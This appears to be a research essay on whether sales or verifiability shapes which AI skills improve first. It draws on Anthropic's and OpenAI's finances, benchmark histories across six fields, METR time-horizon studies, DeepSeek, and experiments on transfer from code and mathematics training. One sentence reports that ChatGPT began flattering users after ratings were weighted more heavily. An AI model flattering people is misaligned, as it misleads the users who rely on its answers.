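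OpenAI's models didn't fall far behind on tests. In December 2024 it announced o3, which scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, well above anything Anthropic had released. But the company lacked a tool that programmers trusted with their own files. Its coding tools seem to have matured late more because the company neglected them than because its models lacked skill. OpenAI gained ground quickly once it focused on them. AllMind's *Inside OpenAI’s Race to Catch Up to Claude Code*, a summary of Zeff's article, says that use of OpenAI's revived Codex rose from about 5% of Claude Code's in September 2025 to about 40% in January 2026.

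### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic published its accounts in October and November 2026 because it was about to sell shares. Two blog posts, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) and *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), review or compile the main figures. The table's amounts for the last two quarters of 2025 are calculated from the growth rates in the filing.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter |
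|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 47% |

Anthropic actually earned these sums. Run rates are much higher when a company is growing this fast. Anthropic earned about $4.6 billion in 2025, but Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that its run rate was $9 billion at the end of that year and $80 billion at the end of October 2026.

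Anthropic also had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Sales therefore covered little more than a third of its operating costs that year, compared with about 96% in the first half of 2026. Investors paid for most of the work that made Claude good at code. If demand drove that work, it did so through expected sales, as in Acemoglu and Linn's drug study.

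Claude Code accounted for nearly 20% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, a run rate of about $2.5 billion, according to AllMind. OpenAI's Codex had a run rate of just over $1 billion in January. The 20% figure understates how much Anthropic depends on code, because it excludes coding companies such as Cursor that paid to use Claude in their own products. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes Anthropic's growth in 2026 mainly to businesses' demand for Claude's coding skills, but gives no percentage.

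Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter partly to the models, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Summer may also be a slack season. If the first explanation is right, revenue can respond within months to how good a model is compared with its rivals, which is the reverse of revenue determining model quality. Williams suggests that demand for Claude Code may instead be nearing saturation. In the earlier model of one laboratory, saturation would lower the sales value of further work on coding and push effort toward other skills. But growth was still 47% in the quarter, which seems hard to reconcile with saturation and is about Anthropic's growth rate in late 2025, before the surge.

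### How sales reach training

A sale can change a model only by changing what the company spends on training, whom it employs, what data it has or which tasks it trains the model on.

The effect on computing power is the best documented. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic decides how much to buy by forecasting its revenue a year or two ahead, because data centres take that long to build. He said the company would go bankrupt if it bought for tenfold growth and got fivefold. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has now committed to about $800 billion of computing, far more than the $141 billion it has raised from investors, so future customers will have to pay for most of it.

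Strong sales can also hurt research in the short run. Amodei gave an example with invented numbers. A company buys $100 billion of computing for the year. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher and serving customers takes $60 billion of the computing, revenue at the same prices rises to $180 billion, but only $40 billion of computing is left for training. If serving customers takes just $30 billion, revenue falls to $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, but it has $70 billion of computing for training. Unexpectedly high demand therefore leaves less computing for the next model, and the company can make up the shortfall only when it places its next order.

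The order in which skills mature depends on how a company divides up its computing budget, not just on the budget's size, because the same chips can train a model on anything. OpenAI's credit system is the clearest public example, and Chen disputes the employees' account of how it works in practice.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many of its researchers work on each skill, so any claim that sales shifted their researchers toward code is an inference. Anthropic had meant to stay below 150 people, but after its chatbot became popular in 2023, it sometimes hired more people in a day than it had employed in its first year, and by February 2026 it had 2,500. Some individual hires plainly follow the market. OpenAI recruited Peter Steinberger, who created the popular agent OpenClaw, a month before it announced its shift to business customers, and Briefly reports that Mark Zuckerberg's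 expensive recruiting at Meta was partly an attempt to understand Anthropic's lead in coding.

Customers' data had a documented effect on InstructGPT and, in 2025, on ChatGPT, which began flattering people after OpenAI gave more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. The effect on coding is less certain. Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor* argues that Claude Code gave Anthropic its own record of how developers work, which it had previously seen only through companies like Cursor. AllMind thinks this data could keep rivals out. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so it could train on the chats and coding sessions of individual subscribers who didn't opt out. But the change excluded business customers, and OpenAI stopped training on its own business customers' data by default in 2023. The customers who pay the most may therefore contribute the least data. Anthropic hasn't disclosed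 how much Claude has gained from individual subscribers' data.

AI laboratories also buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A typical task consists of an imitation office program, a job to do in it, and a grader that checks the result. Labelbox, a sponsor of Patel's podcast, advertises these tasks to AI developers. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks over the following year, which is more than a fifth of the $4.6 billion the company earned in 2025.

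Patel thought it odd to pay to train models on spreadsheets and web browsers if they would soon learn such skills unaided. Amodei replied that he could speak only for Anthropic, and that it wasn't trying to cover every skill. As with pretraining, the aim was to train the model on enough different tasks that it could handle ones it hadn't seen. If this works, the choice of tasks should affect the order in which capabilities mature less than the spending on them suggests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells general models, but experiments can test it. The tasks Anthropic buys probably resemble its customers' work, but this is an inference, since the company doesn't publish a list.

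### Work without customers

Amodei's account of reinforcement learning poses a problem for the demand explanation. The field started with mathematics competitions, which nobody pays a model to enter, then moved on to code and has since added many other tasks. Laboratories began with mathematics because such problems are plentiful and easy to check, and they found that scores rose steadily as training went on. On this account, mathematics is more a training exercise than a product, and a company that cared only about sales might still use it if the gains carried over to paid work.

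Both companies have also supported research that isn't aimed at a product. Anthropic funds *interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work internally, and is working on continual learning even though Amodei expects trillions of dollars of revenue without it. His confidence that AI will master a task follows how easily the results can be checked more closely than how well they would sell. He was almost certain about coding, but less sure about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also gave weaker odds on a model that could do a video editor's whole job within one to three years, though he insisted that editing was valuable.

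Working on mathematics may also help a company attract investors and keep its researchers, some of whom leave, as Tworek did, when they can't pursue what interests them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company works on mathematics for these reasons, as practice, or both.

OpenAI broke up its science group in April 2026, apparently putting coding and business software ahead of that kind of research. That autumn, its models proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics. Their research ability evidently kept improving without a dedicated team or a place in the product plan, though this is a small test.

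## Sales and benchmark results compared across fields and laboratories

OpenAI's models got better at mathematics without customers for that skill, but this is only one skill at one company. If sales generally determine the order in which AI capabilities mature, AI should have improved earliest in the fields where it sold best. The table compares six fields. "First sold" is the date of the first well-known paid product in each field.

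| Field | Size of AI sales | First sold | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion in 2026 | June 2022 | SWE-bench Verified: 33%, June 2024 | Same test: 80.9%, November 2025; FrontierCode 2.0: 49.1%, November 2026 |
| Search and research assistance | Part of OpenAI's $25 billion run rate, April 2026 | February 2023 | BrowseComp: 51.5%, April 2025 | 84.0%, February 2026 |
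| Mathematics | Almost none | No major product | FrontierMath Tier 4: about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Biology | $82.5 million in upfront payments to Isomorphic Labs | January 2024 | CASP, hardest proteins: about 40, 2016 | 87, 2020 |
| General office work | About $5.4 billion a year | November 2023 | Remote Labor Index: 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| Robotics | 1.1 million paying users of Tesla's driving software, end of 2025 | October 2016 | No comparable test | Figure's household trials: 56%, 2026 |

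The sales figures are rough estimates because companies seldom publish AI revenue by field. The office figure, for example, is the 15 million paid seats Microsoft reported for 365 Copilot in January 2026 multiplied by the list price of $30 a month. It doesn't account for discounts or include sales by other companies.

### Did sales or skill come first?

Sales of AI coding tools began before the models became much better at coding, and grew rapidly afterward. Copilot could do little more than complete a function when GitHub started charging for it.

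A comparison within coding is more useful because it holds the customers constant. Companies need code that is readable and fits the rest of the project, as well as passing tests. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable a score of 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which only requires the code to pass tests. AI first got good at the part of programming that a program can grade, although customers needed the rest too. Some of the gap may be due to harder tasks in FrontierCode.

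In research assistance, sales came before the benchmark results. OpenAI had been charging for ChatGPT for two years when it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report, in February 2025. That April, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. GPT-4o with a web browser answered 1.9% of them and deep research 51.5%. Anthropic reported 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI trained deep research specifically to browse, presumably because it expected people to pay for it, so demand seems to have driven the improvement. But BrowseComp's questions have short answers that are easy to check, so a high score is little evidence that a ten-page report is sound.

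AI improved at mathematics with almost no sales in that field. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 research problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

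Biology looks similar, at least for protein structure, where AlphaFold matched laboratory accuracy three years before Isomorphic Labs signed its first large deals.

In office work, by contrast, sales appear to have come before strong benchmark results. Microsoft started selling 365 Copilot to large companies in November 2023. Nearly two years later, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, half of which had taken a professional more than 11 hours. Judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent in the paper succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The index leans toward design, video and architecture, so it is only a rough proxy for office work, but it suggests that companies were paying for AI drafts and summaries,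 which employees could correct, long before AI could finish a job alone.

Tesla began selling self-driving even longer before the technology was ready. It started charging $3,000 for "Full Self-Driving Capability" in October 2016, but didn't release a test version that could steer through city streets until October 2020, and then only to a few customers. Household robots are still mostly in trials.

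Whether sales or skill comes first varies by field. Sales came first in research assistance, office work and driving, where a person is on hand to catch mistakes. In mathematics and protein structure, where researchers had an easy, objective way to score answers, skill came first. This pattern fits an explanation based on tractability fairly well. When developers can check answers easily, they can improve a skill a great deal before anyone wants to buy it. Otherwise, a company may sell an immature product and leave the checking to customers.

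### METR's comparison of task lengths

Percentages on different benchmarks don't share a scale, so it is hard to tell which field is ahead. METR tried to solve this by measuring tasks in human working time. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses public scores from nine existing benchmarks. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the basic model is

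P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 100 minutes and β is 0.6. The model then has a 35% chance on a 200-minute task, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes. METR added an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. For some benchmarks it had nothing but an overall score, so it assumed that β was 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the *h* that would produce that score.

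Software, science questions and mathematics contests all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tests where an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, which METR estimated from the time between failures. At that rate a horizon grows about 1.5-fold in a year, compared with 16-fold at the mathematics contests' rate of one doubling every three months or so.

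*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the later speed-up in METR's software measurements, cautions that the measurements cover only coding, which gets a disproportionate share of laboratories' attention. Performance in mathematics contests improved as fast as coding or slightly faster, which is evidence against the explanation that coding improved quickly because it sells. A skill can therefore keep up with coding without the same customer demand. Effort may still matter, since laboratories also put plenty of it into mathematics as a training exercise.

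Automated driving had paying customers from 2016 and an enormous supply of recordings from their cars, yet it improved more slowly than any other field compared here. It also has to be far more reliable than a coding assistant and run on a computer that fits in a car, so the difficulty of checking its output can't fully explain its slow progress.

Computer use better supports the demand explanation. The research group Epoch AI reported in 2025 that on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically needed under two minutes, while the best AI systems managed a little over 40%. Laboratories then started to sell agents that click through office software, and by March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test. A weak skill improved once there was a market for it, as the demand explanation predicts. But a program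 can check most of these tasks too, and inaccurate mouse clicks, to which OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined, were fairly easy to fix.

METR also looked at SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. A job's price was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. This is mainly a reason not to use price as a measure of difficulty. It is only weak evidence about demand, because laboratories don't choose their training based on individual freelance jobs.

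The data have large gaps. Several benchmarks had no human timings, so METR estimated them. For one mathematics contest, the estimates came from a researcher who had sat the exam several times. The data included almost nothing on management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### How the measurements have held up

After METR (2026) revised its software tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. By then, the models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. About a month earlier, Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's *Task-Completion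 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Outside checks have supported the trend more strongly than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, including cases where nobody finished the task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

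A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Computer use had horizons of a couple of minutes in early 2025. If the same pattern holds there, its next gains were relatively easy, and some of its quick recovery would have happened even without a market. This is a guess, because Fithian's tasks were software tasks.

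METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the models did worse on the open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

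### Why six fields are too few

Ranking the six fields by sales and by maturity would show how well the two orders agree, but with so few fields, a lot of agreement could arise by chance. The link would be statistically significant on a standard test only if the rankings were identical or differed by swapping one or two pairs of neighbouring fields (a rank correlation of at least 0.886). Even perfect agreement wouldn't identify the cause, because the fields also differ in data, hardware, the effort needed to check results and the consequences of mistakes, and six cases are too few to separate that many explanations.

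The six fields are also not independent cases. The same general models write code, prove theorems and fill in spreadsheets, so one good release improves results in several fields at once. The boundaries between fields are arbitrary. Counting driving and housework as two fields would strengthen the case against demand as an explanation without adding any new facts.

The choice of benchmarks may also bias the comparison, since tasks that are hard to check seldom become popular benchmarks, as Wei noted. One reason is that somebody has to score every important new model, and judges have to review Remote Labor Index projects by hand. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. It also suspects that researchers tend to pick fields where progress is about to happen. This bias could hide evidence for either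 tractability or demand. A good management benchmark would strengthen the case for tractability if management is valuable and AI has barely improved at it, and the case for demand if AI has, unnoticed, become a decent manager.

AI may perform much worse on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Converting general scores into time horizons adds error, but the uncertainty in human timings, a factor of about 2.3, is far too small to explain a 33-fold gap. METR found a smaller gap of the same kind. Its agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole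 of their work than when automatic tests scored it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they object to forecasts that treat success on verifiable tasks as a sign that AI will soon do research by itself. In their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

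The table gives mixed support to the view of Kapoor and colleagues. In the summer and autumn of 2025, the best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index were within 3 percentage points of each other. By late 2026 they were 56 points apart. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which is judged by people, rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, so AI is improving at open-ended work too. Tier 4 scores can also hardly rise any further, so the gap between the two tests will almost certainly shrink, even if AI keeps improving faster on mathematics problems that Tier 4 doesn't include. METR's tasks are better evidence for Kapoor and colleagues because they require judgment about what is worth doing, which a freelance client has usually decided in the brief. But there are few of these tasks, and METR's own employees judged the designs in one of them.

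### DeepSeek

Comparing laboratories avoids some of these problems. If developers start with code and mathematics because those fields sell or help raise money, a laboratory with a rich and patient owner should be freer to start with other fields.

DeepSeek is the best example. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in 2023 with the fund's money. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that restrictions on buying advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek sells access to its models, but at very low prices, and it gives the models themselves away.

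DeepSeek's first release, in November 2023, was DeepSeek Coder, which it trained on 87% code and 13% ordinary text. A general language model followed within the month, and a mathematics model in February 2024. Liang, who was free to ignore customers, gave the tractability explanation for this choice in the same interview. He said mathematics and code were a natural testing ground for AGI because, like the game of Go, they are closed systems in which answers can be verified, so a model might become very capable by teaching itself.

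The mathematics model introduced a training method, *group relative policy optimisation*, that shows why checkable answers are so convenient. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a checker gives each a reward r, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right answer counts for more when right answers are rare. If the model gets all eight right or all eight wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. Earlier methods needed a second neural network to estimate how well the model was likely to do, but here the other answers in the group provide that estimate.

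DeepSeek used this method to train R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest with whole-number answers, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for the model it was built on. On SWE-bench Verified the improvement was much smaller, from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek's researchers explained in their paper that testing a change to a large program takes a long time, which slows down reinforcement learning, so they had done little of it on software engineering. Software engineering had by far the larger market but improved less because each check was slower. Few results separate the two explanations so clearly, although this one concerns a single model, and other laboratories were already spending money to solve the problem of slow tests.

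DeepSeek's choice of code is weaker evidence than its choice of mathematics, because code already had a market in 2023. A trading firm also employs many people who are good at both subjects, and Liang could see what OpenAI was doing. But DeepSeek has kept working on mathematics. In November 2025 it released DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes full proofs and uses a second model to check them for gaps. The system reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

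DeepSeek no longer has the best model that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among these models and about three months behind the best closed ones. Not having to focus on sales evidently didn't give DeepSeek a lasting lead, though its shortage of chips may have mattered more.

### Safe Superintelligence

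Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They said safe superintelligence would be SSI's first and only product, which would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. SSI raised about $3 billion in under a year. Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever became chief executive.

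As far as outsiders can tell, SSI doesn't fit the pattern of starting with code and mathematics. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise much worse than people do. He compared a model that excels at programming contests after training on every available problem to a student who has practised for 10,000 hours but may have less talent than one who practised for 100. He said SSI was working on this weakness, which no customer had asked it to fix and which is harder to score than a contest.

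He also argued that SSI's budget is not as small as it looks. Larger laboratories use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many products, so they may have less left for any one new idea. This matches some OpenAI staff members' complaints about computing credits. But he did not rule out releasing something earlier than planned, partly because he thought people needed to see powerful AI to understand it.

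At the time of that interview, 17 months after it started, SSI had published no model or benchmark scores. Its stated interests suggest that a laboratory without customers may choose a less tractable problem than its rivals. Until SSI publishes results, its example can't show whether that choice would change the order in which skills mature.

### Do companies study a narrower range of AI?

A much larger sample of organisations comes from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They picked out the AI papers among 1.84 million articles that researchers had posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. An algorithm grouped words that often appear together into topics and described each paper's abstract as a mixture of them. The researchers then measured how varied the topics were. One of their measures adds up, over every pair of different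 topics,

p_i p_j d_ij

where p_i and p_j are the two topics' shares of the research and d_ij is how far apart they are, judged by how seldom they appear in the same papers. With two topics at a distance of 1, an even split scores 0.5 and a 90–10 split scores 0.18.

In repeated samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015, the company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the chips that train neural networks. Academics did relatively more on health, law and ethics. Large technology companies depend on advertising and recommendations for revenue, so demand is an obvious explanation for part of this. Language and vision also had the most data, which suggests that ease of progress mattered too.

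Companies also already specialised in source code before Copilot existed. Self-driving was relatively more common in academic papers, despite its large expected market. This is a reason to be cautious about the data, since companies may not publish their most valuable work.

The evidence from comparing individual organisations is much weaker. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Companies appear narrower in most of the estimates, but only 5 of the 18 estimates are at least twice their standard error, a rough threshold for telling an effect from chance. Nine of the 18 also give each organisation its own baseline, which should absorb any permanent trait, including whether it is a company. Only two of the other nine reach the threshold.

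MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon ranked near the bottom for research variety, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. These universities collaborate heavily with companies, which may have influenced them, or well-informed researchers everywhere may have been moving to the methods that worked best. The study is descriptive and can't distinguish between these explanations, and its data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

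### Can products on sale predict technical advances?

The other statistical study, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), is about electronic components, not AI. It uses 1.74 million component records collected from two distributors' catalogues. It is relevant because it tests whether the products on the market help to predict which technical capabilities will improve next.

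The frontier for each capability, such as the clock speed of a memory chip, is the level that only the best 1% of products reach. An *advance* is a year in which this frontier improves by more than about 26%. In a close study of 29 capabilities, 49 of 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. Most of the products companies sold stayed far behind, and typically only 1.46% of the records came within a quarter of the frontier.

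M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities with two models. The simple model used only the frontier's history. The second added 20 facts about the market, including the number of products, competition between manufacturers and how ordinary products were changing. They trained both models on earlier years and tested them on later years, from 2005 to 2023.

Adding the market data made the forecasts worse. The chance that a model would rank a randomly chosen advance above a randomly chosen case with no advance fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and the forecasts were worse in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave chances of 20–30%, advances followed only 11% of the time.

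This is weak evidence against demand. There were only 262 advances in the test years, and a model with 24 inputs can easily fit noise when it has so few events to learn from. The catalogues also contain no prices or quantities sold, so a part that sold ten million units counts the same as one that sold ten. A technical advance enters the data only when a company puts it on sale, so commercial decisions have already shaped the frontier that the model is meant to predict.

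## Training experiments on what carries over from coding and mathematics

Controlled experiments can show whether training for one skill improves another, which product catalogues and benchmark scores can't. If the gains carry over to many other skills, a company that sells only coding tools could still end up with a model that is good at most things.

### Code in pretraining

Developers add code to pretraining data even when they aren't building a programming tool. Code made up 17% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3, about four times its share for Llama 2. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this improves anything besides programming. In one experiment, six models with 470 million parameters were trained on equal amounts of data, ranging from no code to only code. The model trained on 25% code was best at reasoning in ordinary language, but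 it scored only 3.4% higher than the model trained on no code (a score of 50 would become 51.7). Compared with that same no-code model, scores for factual knowledge were 3.4% lower at 25% code and 31% lower at 75%.

The study's better-known figure, an 8.2% improvement in reasoning, comes from a model trained differently, first on half code and half text and then mostly on text. Its factual knowledge also improved by about 4%, so code seems to do less harm when plenty of text follows it. Code in pretraining raised coding scores as much as twelvefold, which makes the gains in reasoning and knowledge look modest.

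When the total amount of training data is fixed, adding code means removing text, so a change in a model's scores could come from either. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained small models both with the total fixed and with extra code added to the same text. In both cases, more code made the models better at arithmetic and at translating sentences into logical notation. It made them worse at general knowledge and at turning active sentences into passive ones. Across a large set of non-coding tasks, code helped substantially on some and increased the variation between tasks, but had no statistically significant effect on the average.

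Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, dispute that code improves reasoning in general. They used far more data, about 10 trillion words and pieces of words, and separated pure code from pages that mix code with explanation. Including pure code lowered average mathematics scores by 14% compared with a model trained on more of the other data instead. The drop was negligible on one set of school word problems but reached 47% on olympiad problems. They suspect that the mixed pages produced much of the benefit in earlier studies.

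This comparison puts code at a disadvantage because "everything else" included mathematics, so the model without code was also trained on more mathematics. If code had made up a fifth of the data, for example, removing it would have increased the amount of mathematics by a quarter. The result shows that code is a poor substitute for mathematics text, which is a weaker claim than that code harms mathematical reasoning.

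Code and mathematics seem to share something useful in their layout. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise code and used it to pick out mathematics text with a similar structure, such as derivations in indented steps. Training on more of this text, without increasing the total amount of mathematics, raised mathematics scores by about 18% and lowered coding scores by about 1%. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that damaging the structure of training code did more harm than changing its meaning.

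Code may be least useful for understanding the physical world. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine pretraining mixtures that were 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code tended to score worse on two tests of physical common sense (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and somewhat better on social reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found drops of about 2% on the same two tests. The effects are small, and results from small models may not hold for larger ones, but they give no reason to expect that training on code will also produce better household robots.

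### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Reinforcement learning is a more direct test, because companies use it to train models in the skills they sell. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found one of the largest effects in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had only been pretrained, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer, and another by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

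| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Imitating another model taught the model mathematics nearly as well as reinforcement learning did, but made it much worse at coding and following instructions. Reinforcement learning probably did less damage because the model trains on its own answers, so it changes less than when it copies another model. The researchers measured smaller changes in word probabilities in the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

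Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. A model fresh from pretraining often rambles or answers in the wrong format, and almost any training with a grader will correct that. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to repair real software, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 63.2 to 73.7. When right answers in the wrong format also counted, the score rose only from 70.9 to 73.7, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent spillover was better formatting.

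That may be why models that already know how to answer questions show much less carry-over. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on coding problems, and one on questions that need specialist knowledge. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost an average of 1.8 in the other two fields. It got better at coding but worse on tests that included medicine, law and finance. The coding copy also got worse on those tests. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

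In the study, training on specialist knowledge improved the model's mathematics but made it worse at specialist knowledge. Hu and colleagues suggest that subjects such as law and medicine share no common way of reasoning, so practice in one doesn't help with another. Some of the most valuable professional skills may therefore each need their own training.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 existing models with the versions their developers had started from. On average, reinforcement learning had raised scores by 2.9 points in the fields it covered and lowered them by 3.2 in other fields. Changes outside the training fields ranged from a 28-point loss to a 24-point gain, and the developers had used different methods, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. *CARE-RL* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which mathematics training raised mathematics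 scores by 8.2 points and lowered scores in chat and following instructions by an average of 1.0.

### Why the same training helps one model and harms another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. How mathematics training affects other tasks therefore depends on the model as well as the subject.

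Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. In a simplified version of their theory with one training problem, the chance of using a strategy on a new problem becomes proportional to

p × g^c

where p is the chance before training, g is how many times likelier the strategy became on the training problem, and c is how similar the model finds the two problems. Suppose a model solves a training problem by algebra half the time and by trying every case half the time, and training shifts this to 80% and 20%. Then g is 1.6 for algebra and 0.4 for trying every case. On a new problem with c = 0.5, where the model used to choose algebra 70% of the time, it now does so 82% of the time. That helps if the new problem needs algebra. If the problem can only be solved by trying every case, the chance of choosing the right strategy falls from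 30% to 18%.

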